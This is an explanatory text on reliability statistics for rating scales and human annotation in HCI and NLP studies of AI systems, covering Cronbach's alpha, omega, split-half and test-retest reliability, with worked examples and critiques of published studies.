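Researchers have to recode negatively worded items before calculating Cronbach's alpha. Half of the ten statements in the System Usability Scale are criticisms, so a user who likes a system will agree with five and disagree with five. Answers range from 1 to 5, and subtracting the answers to the criticisms from 6 makes a higher number favorable on every item. Without this step, many of the correlations between items are negative, and alpha can fall below zero.

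### Assumptions, and omega as an alternative

*Cronbach’s alpha in mathematics education research* states that Cronbach's alpha equals the reliability of the total score when the items measure a single construct, all reflect it equally strongly, and have uncorrelated errors. The guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* note that items rarely reflect a construct equally strongly.

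Unequal items do fairly little harm. As long as the errors are uncorrelated, Cronbach's alpha is a lower bound, so the real reliability is at least as high. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, defend alpha because a cautious estimate of quality is still useful.

Omega removes the need for equally strong items. Researchers first use factor analysis to estimate each item's loading, which is the strength of its link to the construct. For a scale with one construct, they then calculate:

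omega = (sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances)

Suppose four standardized items have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The loadings sum to 2.6, and the square of that is 6.76. Each item's error variance is 1 minus its squared loading, and the four error variances sum to 2.14. Omega is 6.76 / (6.76 + 2.14), or 0.76, compared with 0.73 for Cronbach's alpha. *Best Alternatives to Cronbach's Alpha Reliability in Realistic Conditions* (Trizano-Hermosilla and Alvarado, 2016) found omega the better choice throughout its simulations of scales with one construct. But the gap in this example is only 0.03, even though the strongest loading is more than twice the weakest, so switching to omega will seldom change a study's conclusions.

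Correlated errors are more serious because they can make Cronbach's alpha too high. The theory treats items as repeated measurements of the same thing, but *Scale validation in applied health research* points out that this would require returning respondents to their original state after every answer. Users remember their previous answers. Suppose four items each have a loading of 0.6, so that reliability and alpha are both 0.69. If two of the items are worded so similarly that their errors correlate at 0.5, alpha rises to 0.74, while the share of variance due to the construct falls to 0.64. Omega will also be too high unless the researchers model the overlap.

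*To Check or Not to Check?* disputes these conditions, arguing that Cronbach's alpha requires no assumption about the number of constructs if the items are a representative sample from some domain. Alpha then estimates how well users' scores would match their scores on another sample of items from that domain. This reasoning works well for an exam drawn from a large bank of questions, but it is harder to apply to three items that a team wrote for one study, because nobody has defined the domain they came from.

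### Length and the 0.70 convention

Adding items raises Cronbach's alpha even if the new items are no better than the old ones:

| Number of items | Cronbach's alpha if the average correlation is 0.3 | Average correlation needed to reach 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The gain is real, in that a total of ten answers contains proportionally less random error than a total of three. But it is no sign that the ten items belong together any better. Readers can work out the average correlation themselves:

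average correlation = Cronbach's alpha / (k − (k − 1) × Cronbach's alpha)

Many researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which develops two scales for people who work with AI, calls values between 0.6 and 0.7 "questionable", from 0.7 "acceptable", from 0.8 "good" and from 0.9 "excellent". As the table shows, the same cut-off is more than twice as demanding for three items as for ten. The cut-off should also depend on what the scores are for, since Ellis showed that a comparison of groups can succeed at much lower reliability.

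The teamwork study also gives a range of Cronbach's alpha values across its experimental conditions instead of one pooled figure. For a nine-item scale of how transparent and predictable a system seems, alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.92, which implies average correlations between items of about 0.39 to 0.56. Pooling can hide weak consistency. Suppose five items correlate at 0.3 among users of each version of the writing assistant, but users of the new version score one standard deviation higher on every item. Alpha is then 0.68 within each version and 0.80 for all users together, because the pooled figure includes the difference between versions.

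With few respondents, the coefficient is too uncertain to compare with any cut-off. *Empathic Prompting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that takes non-verbal signals into account, reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.647 for the System Usability Scale, with a 95% interval from −0.119 to 0.958. For another scale it reports 0.727, which it calls acceptable, with an interval from 0.136 to 0.968. The usual formula gives intervals this wide for five respondents. The study acknowledges that such results cannot be strong evidence. Even with the sixty users of the writing assistant, an alpha of 0.70 for five items would have an interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.80.

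### High values

A high Cronbach's alpha does not prove that the items measure a single construct. Suppose the developers write three items about the assistant's speed and three about its tone. The six pairs of items on the same topic each correlate at 0.8, and the nine pairs on different topics don't correlate at all. The average correlation is 0.32, so alpha is (6 × 0.32) / (1 + 5 × 0.32), or 0.74. The scale passes the usual cut-off, but a user who loves the speed and hates the tone can get the same total as one who is indifferent to both. Separate scores for speed and tone would each have an alpha of 0.92. The developers could see the problem by looking at the individual correlations.

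*Supporting Construction Worker Well-Being with a Multi-Agent Conversational AI System* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion than its figures allow. Users answered three items on whether the AI felt human-like, whether its answers were practical, and whether they intended to adopt it. Cronbach's alpha for these items was 0.911 for the new system and 0.817 for the baseline, and the study concludes that they measure one coherent construct. However, it takes its cut-offs from *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, which warns that internal consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a single construct.

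The alpha of 0.911 implies an average correlation of about 0.77 between the three items, so their ratings rose and fell together. The items may reflect a single attitude, or people who enjoyed the session may have given high ratings regardless of the item. In either case, the combined score can't show whether the system seemed more human or merely gave better advice, and anyone who wants to improve the system needs to know which.

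A very high Cronbach's alpha on a short scale is a reason to check whether the items repeat one another. With five items, an alpha of 0.95 requires an average correlation of 0.79 between items, which is hard to reach unless they are close to paraphrases, such as "The assistant is useful" and "The assistant is helpful". The developers could then cut several items and lose little information, or replace them with items on other aspects of usefulness. With 20 items, an alpha of 0.95 requires an average correlation of only 0.49 and is unremarkable.

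Careless respondents can also raise Cronbach's alpha. For example, five items that correlate at 0.3 have an alpha of 0.68. If six of sixty users tick the same box for every item, some choosing high boxes and some low ones, and their answers have the same average and spread as everyone else's, the average correlation rises to 0.37 and alpha to 0.75. The scale then passes the 0.70 threshold only because a tenth of its respondents did not read the items. Including some negatively worded items guards against this, because after recoding, these users' answers contradict each other and lower alpha.

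### Single items, pairs and checklists

Cronbach's alpha cannot be calculated for a single item, because the formula would divide by zero. The developers can still estimate how much reliability they would lose by using only one item. If a five-item usefulness scale has an alpha of 0.80, the average correlation between items is 0.44, which is roughly the reliability of one item. A true difference of 0.40 standard deviations between versions would then appear as 0.27, instead of 0.36 with the full scale. For a broad construct such as trust, the wording of a single item also determines which aspect the study measures. Single items are easier to defend for concrete questions, such as how often the user sent a draft without changing it. To check the reliability of a single item directly, researchers have to ask it again later.

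A two-item scale has only one inter-item correlation from which to estimate internal consistency. The review *Measures of public attitudes towards science* recommends the Spearman–Brown coefficient for such scales, though it doesn't consider two items an adequate measure of a construct. Cronbach's alpha gives the same result when the two items have equal variances.

Some questionnaires need not be internally consistent. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* distinguishes scales from indexes, such as lists of stressful life events, in which no underlying construct causes the answers. A checklist of faults in the writing assistant would be an index. Users who report that it misspelled a name may not report that it lost their formatting, but the number of faults is still informative. A low Cronbach's alpha would therefore not be a reason to drop entries.

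### Split-half reliability

To measure split-half reliability, researchers divide the items of a scale into two halves, score each user on both, and correlate the two sets of scores. Because each half has only half the items, the correlation understates the reliability of the whole scale. Researchers correct for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of a scale twice as long as each half. A correlation of 0.6 between the halves becomes (2 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.6), or 0.75.

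The result depends on how the items are split. The six items on speed and tone can be divided into equal halves in ten ways. If all the speed items are in one half and all the tone items in the other, the halves don't correlate and the reliability is 0. In each of the other nine splits, one half has two speed items and one tone item, and the other has one speed item and two tone items. These halves correlate at 0.70, which gives a corrected reliability of 0.82. The average over all ten splits is (9 × 0.82 + 0) / 10, or 0.74, which equals Cronbach's alpha for these items.

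Cronbach's alpha is always the average of the split-half coefficients over every split into halves of equal size, provided the correction allows for halves with unequal variances. Researchers therefore no longer need to rely on a single arbitrary split for most questionnaires. The spread between splits is still informative. Here, the one coefficient of 0 shows that the items cover two separate topics, which can't be seen from the average.

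### Splitting people or judgements

Researchers can also split the raters into two groups and check whether both groups give the same texts or images similar average ratings. This tests how consistent the raters are, not the questionnaire items.

| What researchers split | What they correlate | What a high value shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items of a scale | Each user's scores on the two halves | Similar items would rank the users in much the same way |
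| Raters or participants | Each text's average ratings from the two groups | Similar raters would rank the texts in much the same way |

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) used this design to choose pictures for an experiment. Online, 169 people rated from 0 to 100 whether faces looked AI-generated. They gave 6,760 ratings of 320 faces, or about 21 per face. The average ratings from two random halves of the group correlated at 0.70, or 0.83 after correction. This supports using the averages to select faces, but it doesn't mean that individuals agreed, because an average of 21 ratings can have a reliability of 0.83 when a single rating has a reliability of only 0.19.

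Mitrevska and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 "across raters". They treat raters as items and faces as respondents, so alpha estimates the reliability of the average rating, as the corrected split-half value does. Alpha can legitimately be used this way, but the standard formula requires every rater to rate every face, and each person saw only about 40 faces. They don't explain in their description of the analysis how they handled the missing ratings, so the split-half value of 0.83 is easier to interpret.

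A single random split can give an unusually high or low correlation by chance. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, avoided this by randomly splitting the participants into two groups 10,000 times. The participants had rated how natural computer-generated scenes looked before and after a change to the shadows, reflections or light direction. For each split, Fukiage calculated how much less natural each altered image seemed to each group, then correlated the two groups' results. The average correlation was 0.960 for shadows, 0.932 for reflections and 0.668 for light direction.

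These values are uncorrected, so they describe half the sample, which for light direction is eight of 16 people. The Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.80 for all 16. Fukiage uses the uncorrected values as a reference for how well generative models predict human ratings. A model could exceed these values, since one that predicted the true values perfectly would correlate with the 16 people's averages at about √0.80, or 0.89. The 10,000 repetitions remove the chance effect of any single split, but not the uncertainty from having only 16 participants.

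How Fukiage selected those 16 participants matters more. The light-direction task began with 52 people, and Fukiage excluded 36 of them (69%) because their ratings correlated too weakly with the average of the others. Selecting people for agreement is bound to raise their measured agreement. Among the excluded participants, the split-half correlation was only 0.144. They rated original and altered images almost the same (a difference of 0.05 points, compared with 1.00 in the retained group). They may have been careless, or they may have been unable to see the change, in which case the 0.668 describes only the minority who could. Fukiage reports the exclusions in full and shows that the models' correlations with human ratings barely change when all participants are included.

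### Best-worst scaling

In NLP, researchers have used split-half reliability to compare two ways of collecting judgements. With an ordinary rating scale, a rater gives each text a number. With best-worst scaling, the rater sees several texts at once, usually four, and picks the one with the most of some quality and the one with the least. As *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains, these two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons. If A is best and D is worst, only the order of B and C remains open. *You are an expert annotator* (2024), which applies the method with a language model as the rater, gives the formula for a text's score:

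score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

A text that raters saw eight times, choosing it as best five times and as worst once, scores 4 / 8, or 0.5.

Ordinary agreement coefficients are unsuitable for best-worst scaling. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017), which used the method to score words for emotions such as anger and joy, explains that disagreement can be useful. If two words express almost equal anger, raters will split between them, and the words will correctly receive similar scores, but the split would lower kappa. Researchers instead check that the final scores, which should remain stable, do so. They randomly divide the judgements of each set of four words into two halves, calculate every word's score from each half, and correlate the two sets of scores.

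*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compares the two methods using more than 64,000 judgements each of how positive or negative words and phrases are. The split-half correlation, averaged over 100 random splits, was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for rating scales, a statistically significant difference. The advantage of best-worst scaling was larger for phrases, which are harder to judge than single words.

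With that many judgements, either method is reliable enough for most purposes. The comparison is more useful to teams with small budgets, who want as much reliability as possible from each judgement. It also shows that split-half designs are well established in NLP, so the lack of a known method does not explain their absence from the SPHERE review.

For the writing assistant, best-worst scaling would work well for comparing the two versions, as long as each set of four mixes texts from both. It would not help the developers decide which texts are good enough to release. Every set has a best and a worst text, so if all texts appear equally often, the scores average zero whether the whole batch is excellent or terrible.

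### Cronbach's alpha of 0.925 beside an ICC of 0.131

Readers can interpret a value of Cronbach's alpha only if they know what it was calculated over, because researchers can put raters, texts or models in the place of items. In *SEE2REFINE*, Xia, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to design signals that tell pedestrians what a self-driving vehicle will do, such as the movements of a pair of artificial eyes. In the user study, nine people rated the eyes and nine others rated a light bar. Each participant watched signals from five models in eight traffic situations. Cronbach's alpha was 0.925 for the eyes and 0.953 for the light bar, while the ICC was 0.131 for the eyes and 0.087 for the light bar.

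In Xia and colleagues' study, nine participants rated five models on six qualities, including trust, perceived safety and mental workload. They gave a single rating for each quality, so there was no multi-item scale to test. The researchers instead calculated Cronbach's alpha for each quality across the models, treating the models as items and the participants as respondents.

This calculation gives a high coefficient if participants who rate one model highly also rate the others highly. If each participant gave all five models the same rating, but that rating differed between participants, Cronbach's alpha would be 1 even though the ratings would not show which model was better. The value of 0.925 therefore mainly shows that participants were consistently lenient or strict across the models.

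Xia and colleagues don't state the form of their ICC, but they interpret it as absolute agreement. Differences in strictness between participants therefore lower the ICC, while they raise Cronbach's alpha. Suppose the variance is 0.2 between models, 1.0 between participants and 0.4 for the residual:

| Coefficient | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cronbach's alpha across five models | 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.4 / 5) | 0.93 |
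| ICC for absolute agreement, one participant | 0.2 / (0.2 + 1.0 + 0.4) | 0.125 |
| ICC for consistency, mean of nine participants | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4 / 9) | 0.82 |

These invented variances almost reproduce the two published figures, so the figures are compatible. Only the last row matters for the study's purpose, because it shows how reliably the nine participants together distinguish the models.

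Xia and colleagues don't report that coefficient, but readers can calculate it from the F statistics in their analysis of variance, as 1 − 1 / F. For the eyes, F ranges from 3.73 to 5.41 across the six qualities, giving reliabilities of 0.73 to 0.82. For the light bar, five qualities have reliabilities between 0.75 and 0.93. The sixth, mental workload, has an F of 1.20 and a reliability of 0.17, although its Cronbach's alpha was above 0.90, like that of every other quality. The participants differed consistently in how much effort they reported, but their ratings barely distinguished the models.

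Xia and colleagues argue that high internal consistency is the main requirement because they compare models within each participant, and that the low ICC only limits generalization to settings that need stable scores. They are right that such comparisons don't require absolute agreement, but Cronbach's alpha across models doesn't support the comparisons either, as the workload ratings show. The evidence for a difference between models comes from the F tests, which cover all five models, including three strong commercial ones. A significant F could reflect only the gap between the commercial models and the rest, so it doesn't by itself show that training improved the team's own model.

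The low ICC also suggests that one participant's rating of 6 for trust means little, because another participant might give the same signal a 3.

### How often researchers check their scales

The most detailed count comes from research on user experience in general. Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement practices in user experience (UX) research*, reviewed 60 papers that used scales, published at the HCI conference CHI from 2019 to 2022:

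| What the paper reported | Papers out of 60 |
| --- | --- |
| Any check on the quality of a scale | 22 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 20 |
| Omega | 1 |
| Factor analysis to explore which items belong together | 2 |
| Factor analysis to confirm an expected structure | 4 |
| The wording of every item | 18 |
| A reason for choosing each scale | 12 |

In the review by Perrig and colleagues, a third of the papers reported Cronbach's alpha, compared with one of 39 in the SPHERE review. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Perrig and colleagues included only papers that used scales and left out those whose only measures were single items that the researchers had written themselves. They counted what papers reported, so some teams may have run checks without mentioning them.

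All but one of the papers used at least one scale with a citation, and 21 used scales of their own, usually alongside cited ones. A citation is weak evidence of quality, though, because Perrig and colleagues did not examine whether anyone had tested the cited scale. In 33 papers, researchers reported adapting at least one scale, for instance by rewording items or leaving some out. Adapting a scale apparently did not make them more likely to test it, since 12 of these 33 papers (36%) reported a quality check, compared with 10 of the 27 papers without an adaptation (37%).

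Replacing "the system" with "the assistant" in a questionnaire probably has little effect. Leaving out items lowers Cronbach's alpha by a predictable amount if the remaining items are typical of the scale. For example, alpha falls from 0.85 to about 0.77 when a ten-item scale is cut to six items. Leaving out all the items on one aspect of a construct also changes what the score means, and coefficients can't be used to detect this. Readers could judge such changes if they saw the items, but 15 of the 33 papers with an adapted scale gave none.

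Results are hard to combine when studies use many different scales. Perrig and colleagues found 85 cited scales in the 60 papers, and 60 of those scales each appeared in only one paper. Researchers mostly agreed on using the System Usability Scale to measure usability, but they did not agree on how to measure enjoyment.

Older work on speech interfaces relied even more on homemade questionnaires. *The State of Speech in HCI* (Clark, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) found that 40 of 68 papers used questionnaires, most of them custom-built and with little testing of reliability or validity. Recent research on virtual and augmented reality has similar problems. *How Do We Evaluate Experiences in Immersive Environments?* (Li, He and Kristensson, 2026) reviewed 375 papers and describes questionnaires that researchers modified without clear justification or validation, cited inconsistently or combined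 ad hoc. By contrast, *Measures of public attitudes towards science* found reliability tests in 88% of cases, though most relied on Cronbach's alpha, often without considering its assumptions.

Perrig and colleagues recommend using a published scale unchanged when one fits the construct. Researchers who have to change it should explain why, print the items and test the new version. With enough respondents, they should report both Cronbach's alpha and omega. If the sample is too small, they should at least cite earlier evidence that the scale works.

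Scales built for research on human-AI systems include the two in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* and the 13-item scale in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which measures how far an AI seems to share the user's values. The 13-item scale has two dimensions, whether the AI understands those values and whether its behaviour reflects them, so a study should report internal consistency for each separately. There is also a six-item short form. If its items are divided equally between the dimensions, each score depends on three items, which have to correlate at 0.44 on average for internal consistency to reach the customary 0.70.

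## Test-retest checks on raters and users

Cronbach's alpha is calculated from a single sitting, so it can't separate a user's lasting opinion from that day's mood. Suppose lasting differences between users account for 60% of the variance in usefulness scores, mood for 20%, and random error on individual items for the other 20%. Mood raises or lowers all of a user's answers together, so it counts as part of the true score, and alpha is 0.80. If the same users answer again two weeks later, in unrelated moods, their two scores correlate at only 0.60.

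The 0.60 is the scale's test-retest reliability. For raters, the usual term is intra-rater or intra-annotator agreement. Researchers calculate it with the same coefficients they use for agreement between raters, such as Cohen's kappa for labels or the ICC for scores, treating the two occasions as two raters.

### What to repeat, and when

In a test-retest check, the same person rates the same units or answers the same items twice, without access to the earlier answers. To test their raters, the developers of the writing assistant could draw a random sample of texts that each rater has already scored and mix them into a later batch in a new order. They should not pick only the texts that caused trouble, because the result would then describe the raters' consistency only on hard texts.

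The gap between test and retest should be long enough for people to forget their answers and short enough that the construct should not change. An email stays the same, so the developers can wait several weeks before asking a rater to score it again. A user's opinion of the assistant can change in an afternoon if it sends a client the wrong date. Users are also more likely to remember their answers to a few questionnaire items than raters are to remember their scores for a hundred texts.

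Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, tested a 13-item scale of how critically people think when they use AI. They retested one group after a week, a common choice for limiting both recall of earlier answers and real change, and another after two weeks to reduce recall further. They based the sample size on the precision they wanted, calculating that 89 people would give a 95% interval 0.15 wide if the ICC was 0.80. In the one-week group of 92 people, the ICC was 0.70 and the interval was 0.21 wide (0.58 to 0.79).

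Raters tend to become less consistent as the gap between ratings grows. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 experiment by Xuansong Li and others in which people matched words in a text to words in its translation. Their consistency fell steadily over gaps of one week, two weeks and a month. Kiritchenko and Mohammad saw a similar decline over gaps of minutes to days. Raters may have remembered their answers at the shorter gaps, which would make those figures too high, or their standards may have drifted over the longer ones.

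### What a correlation misses

A correlation between two sittings, like one between two raters, ignores a shift that affects every score equally. If five users rate the assistant's usefulness at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and all give one point more the next time, the correlation is 1.0. The ICC for absolute agreement is lower. The variance is 2.5 between users and 0.5 between the averages of the two sittings, with no residual:

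absolute agreement = 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.83

If the developers plan to compare this month's average with last month's, they need this ICC and should also report the average change. The same one-point shift would reduce the ICC to 0.50 if the variance between users were only 0.5.

Lau and colleagues report that the correlation and the ICC were both 0.70 after one week and both 0.65 after two weeks. Because the two coefficients matched each time, the average score can hardly have changed.

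Some researchers add a paired t-test, as in *Towards validating a chatbot usability scale* (2023), but this tests only whether the average score changed. If half the users go up by two points and half go down by two, the test finds nothing, even though every user's score changed. With few users, it can also miss a real change in the average.

### The smallest detectable change

When one user's score rises from 4 to 5, the developers may want to know whether that user's opinion improved or the difference is only noise. The smallest detectable change is the size a change must reach before random error becomes an unlikely explanation. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a test-retest reliability of 0.75:

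1. Error makes up 25% of the variance, so the typical error in one score, called the standard error of measurement, is 1 × √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5.
2. A change is the difference between two scores that each contain error. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the typical error in the change is √2 × 0.5 = 0.71.
3. If errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of the changes that they alone produce are smaller than 1.96 × 0.71 = 1.39.

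In one line:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

A one-point rise is therefore within ordinary noise, and the developers would need to see a rise of about 1.4 points before treating it as a real change in a user. Even if none of the sixty users had really changed, about three would pass this limit by chance.

| Test-retest reliability | Smallest detectable change, in standard deviations |
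| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.62 |

Calculating the smallest detectable change requires test-retest reliability rather than Cronbach's alpha, which leaves out differences between days. In the mood example, an alpha of 0.80 would give a change of 1.24 standard deviations, while the retest reliability of 0.60 gives 1.75.

Lau and colleagues conclude that their results support using the scale for repeated measurements. That is reasonable for groups, but at reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.65, one person's score would have to change by 1.5 or 1.6 standard deviations to be distinguishable from measurement error. *Development of the nursing artificial intelligence readiness scale for nursing students* reports a much higher reliability, with an ICC of 0.952 for 45 students over two weeks. Their scores averaged about 72 points, and the published figures still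 imply a smallest detectable change of about 7 points.

With sixty users and a reliability of 0.75, the smallest detectable change in the group's average is 1.39 / √60, or 0.18. This figure accounts only for random error, not for a cause that affects everyone at once, such as an outage on the day of the second questionnaire.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

NLP studies rarely give the same rater the same units twice. The SPHERE review found no test-retest check in 39 papers on human-AI systems. Abercrombie and colleagues searched for such checks in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, in September 2022. Their searches returned 138 publications, of which 56 reported agreement within raters. That is under 0.07% of the more than 80,000 papers in the archive at the time. The share would be higher if it counted only papers that use raters, but 56 is still very few for a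 field that depends so much on human labels.

More than half of the 56 papers were about machine translation. In 15, the time between the first and repeat ratings was unclear. Most of the others repeated items within the same session, and the longest gap was a year. Researchers who gave a reason for the check usually cited quality control. None suggested that a rater's inconsistency might be informative in itself.

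Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own experiment. They took 50 units from each of four published English datasets and recruited people online to label all 200, then label them again two weeks later. Of the 30 people who began, 16 finished both rounds.

| Task | Same label from two people | Same label from one person, two weeks apart | Cohen's kappa between people | Cohen's kappa within a person |
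| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| All four tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% | 0.04 | 0.23 |

People changed about a quarter of their labels. The changes were spread across all participants rather than concentrated in a few careless ones, with individuals repeating between 67.5% and 81.5% of their labels. Abercrombie and colleagues cite their earlier study of hate speech, which found almost the same self-agreement (74.5%) over a similar period.

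The percentages are not corrected for chance, and the kappas in the paper's appendix are much lower. Together, the two sets of figures imply that labels would match about two thirds of the time by chance alone. Two people therefore agreed barely more often than chance, and one person's two sets of labels matched only moderately more often than chance.

Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose units on which the original raters had disagreed, so both kinds of agreement are almost certainly lower than they would be in a random sample. The comparison between the columns is more useful than the levels. Two people gave different labels about 33% of the time, and the same person gave different labels on a second reading about 26% of the time. Inconsistency within individual raters could therefore account for most of the disagreement between people on these units, leaving only about 7 or 8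 percentage points to be explained by lasting differences between them. If the raters remembered some of their first answers, that share would be smaller still.

For the writing assistant, a test-retest check would change how the developers interpret a low agreement coefficient. Two raters who disagree about whether an email is friendly may have different tastes, or they may both be unsure. The developers can't tell which unless each rater has rated some emails twice.

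### Separating ambiguity from subjectivity

Abercrombie and colleagues propose a matrix that combines the two kinds of agreement, for a whole dataset or for single units:

| | Low agreement between people | High agreement between people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High agreement within a person** | Subjective: people hold different but stable views | Straightforward |
| **Low agreement within a person** | Ambiguous, difficult or carelessly labelled | Systematic error, or values that changed in the whole group |

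Test-retest checks are based on the idea that people will repeat a settled opinion but not a guess. If half the raters always find a blunt email friendly and the other half never do, its friendliness is subjective. If each rater says "friendly" one week and "unfriendly" the next, the email or the question is unclear. The researchers expected that raters who contradict themselves would rarely agree closely with each other, except perhaps after an event such as the #MeToo movement that changes many people's views at once.

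In the experiment, 40% of the units fell in the straightforward quarter of the matrix, 36.5% in the ambiguous quarter, 14.5% in the subjective quarter and 9% in the remaining one. Raters were more consistent, with themselves and with each other, on offensive language and on whether a phrase refers to something. This didn't match the researchers' expectation that social tasks (offensive language and sentiment) would be more subjective than linguistic ones.

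To test the matrix, two postdoctoral researchers in NLP and computational linguistics labelled each unit subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. If the matrix worked, these categories should have matched the patterns of agreement, but the three groups of units hardly differed in either kind of agreement, and the difference was not statistically significant (H = 2.734, p = 0.26). Abercrombie and colleagues say the experiment failed to validate their theory.

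The failure doesn't show that the matrix is wrong, because both the researchers' categories and the units' positions in the matrix were unreliable. The two researchers often disagreed about which units were ambiguous, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks, and even a perfect matrix would correlate poorly with such categories. Each unit's self-agreement came from only 16 people, which gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points, while the observed values had a standard deviation of only 16 points across units. Many units could have fallen in a different quarter of the matrix with another 16 people.

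Labels may also vary for more reasons than two percentages can separate. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, distinguish error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the rater, and argue that each can need a different remedy. A careless rater can give unstable labels, but so can a conscientious one when the text is unclear. For now, the matrix is a reasonable way to choose which units to discuss with raters, but classifying those units still requires asking them.

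### Changed labels that are not mistakes

A rater may give a different label the second time because the first one was wrong. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people look for 20 social influence techniques, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again. Krippendorff's alpha between each person's first and second labels averaged 0.44, and on average people kept 65% of their original labels for a technique.

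Some of the changes look like learning. Raters often replaced a broad label with a more specific one, and after the second round they wrote more detailed comments, worked faster and felt more confident. The psychologists and communication experts were more consistent than the parents, teachers and adolescents (0.51 against 0.39). Language models labelled the main set of dialogues slightly better when given the later labels as examples than when given the earlier ones (similarity scores of 0.536 and 0.521).

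Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the raters may have become more competent, but the evidence is mixed. If the raters had converged on correct labels, they should also have agreed more with each other, but their agreement barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327. Raters can also become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate. They found the second round more demanding and rated their own performance lower, which could reflect either humility gained from learning or fatigue. The test with language models is also hard to interpret because the same raters labelled the main set between the two rounds, after a session that clarified the task. Their second-round labels may fit the main set better simply because they had the same labelling habits in both.

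The developers could settle such questions by including some texts with known answers. If they insert a wrong meeting time into each of 20 emails, a rater who catches 12 of the errors in the first round and 18 in the second has improved. A rater who catches 15 in both rounds but misses different ones each time is inconsistent.

Some parts of a judgement may also be more stable than others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times, five weeks to ten months apart. The boundaries were fairly repeatable, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the labels were not (0.17 to 0.29). In two of the myths, the expert often used the same label in each reading but began it one step earlier or later.

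These figures come from one person, and the labels had names but no definitions, so the results shouldn't be generalized. The approach is still useful for interview coding. A researcher who codes the same transcript twice could check separately whether the passages about "loss of own voice" begin and end in the same places and whether they get the same code. If only the codes change, the obvious thing to try is defining them better.

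Retests also cost money, and raters who have to repeat work may become tired or careless. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes a check that needs only one session, for raters who compare texts in pairs. A rater who prefers text A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If ties are allowed, there are 27 possible sets of answers about three texts, and 13 of them are consistent, so a rater who answers at random will be consistent 48% of the time. The correction for chance works as in kappa:

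consistency = (share of consistent triplets − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48)

A rater who is consistent on nine triplets out of ten scores 0.42 / 0.52, or 0.81. Amidei advises against using the measure where raters can't declare a tie, because random answers are consistent 75% of the time in that case. The measure also suits narrow criteria better than "overall quality", where a rater might judge one pair on grammar and the next on tone. It can't replace a retest for detecting drift, since a rater who is strict in March and lenient in April can be perfectly consistent within each month.

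### Retest results for questionnaires

Some scales for research on human-AI systems have published retest results. The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire comes closest to what the developers need because, in its validation, 26 people used and rated the same three chatbots twice, about two weeks apart. Ulster University dates this validation to August 2019, before the current generation of chatbots. Rafikova and Voronin (2025) adapted another usability scale, the 11-item BUS-11, for Russian-speaking users of generative chatbots in *Оценка удобства использования чат-ботов*.

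| Scale | What it describes | People | Gap | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical thinking in AI use | The user | 92 | One week | ICC 0.70 |
| Critical thinking in AI use | The user | 122 | Two weeks | ICC 0.65 |
| Nursing students' readiness for AI | The user | 45 | Two weeks | ICC 0.95 |
| Chatbot Usability Questionnaire | The system | 26 | About two weeks | Correlation above 0.7 |
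| BUS-11, Russian version | The system | 98 | One to two months | Rank correlation 0.83 |

*Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad* reports a retest correlation of 0.856 for a scale of attitudes to generative AI among 378 postgraduates in China. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.93 for people who took personality questionnaires twice, two weeks apart. Personality should hardly change in two weeks, so a scale describing the user can reasonably aim for that range.

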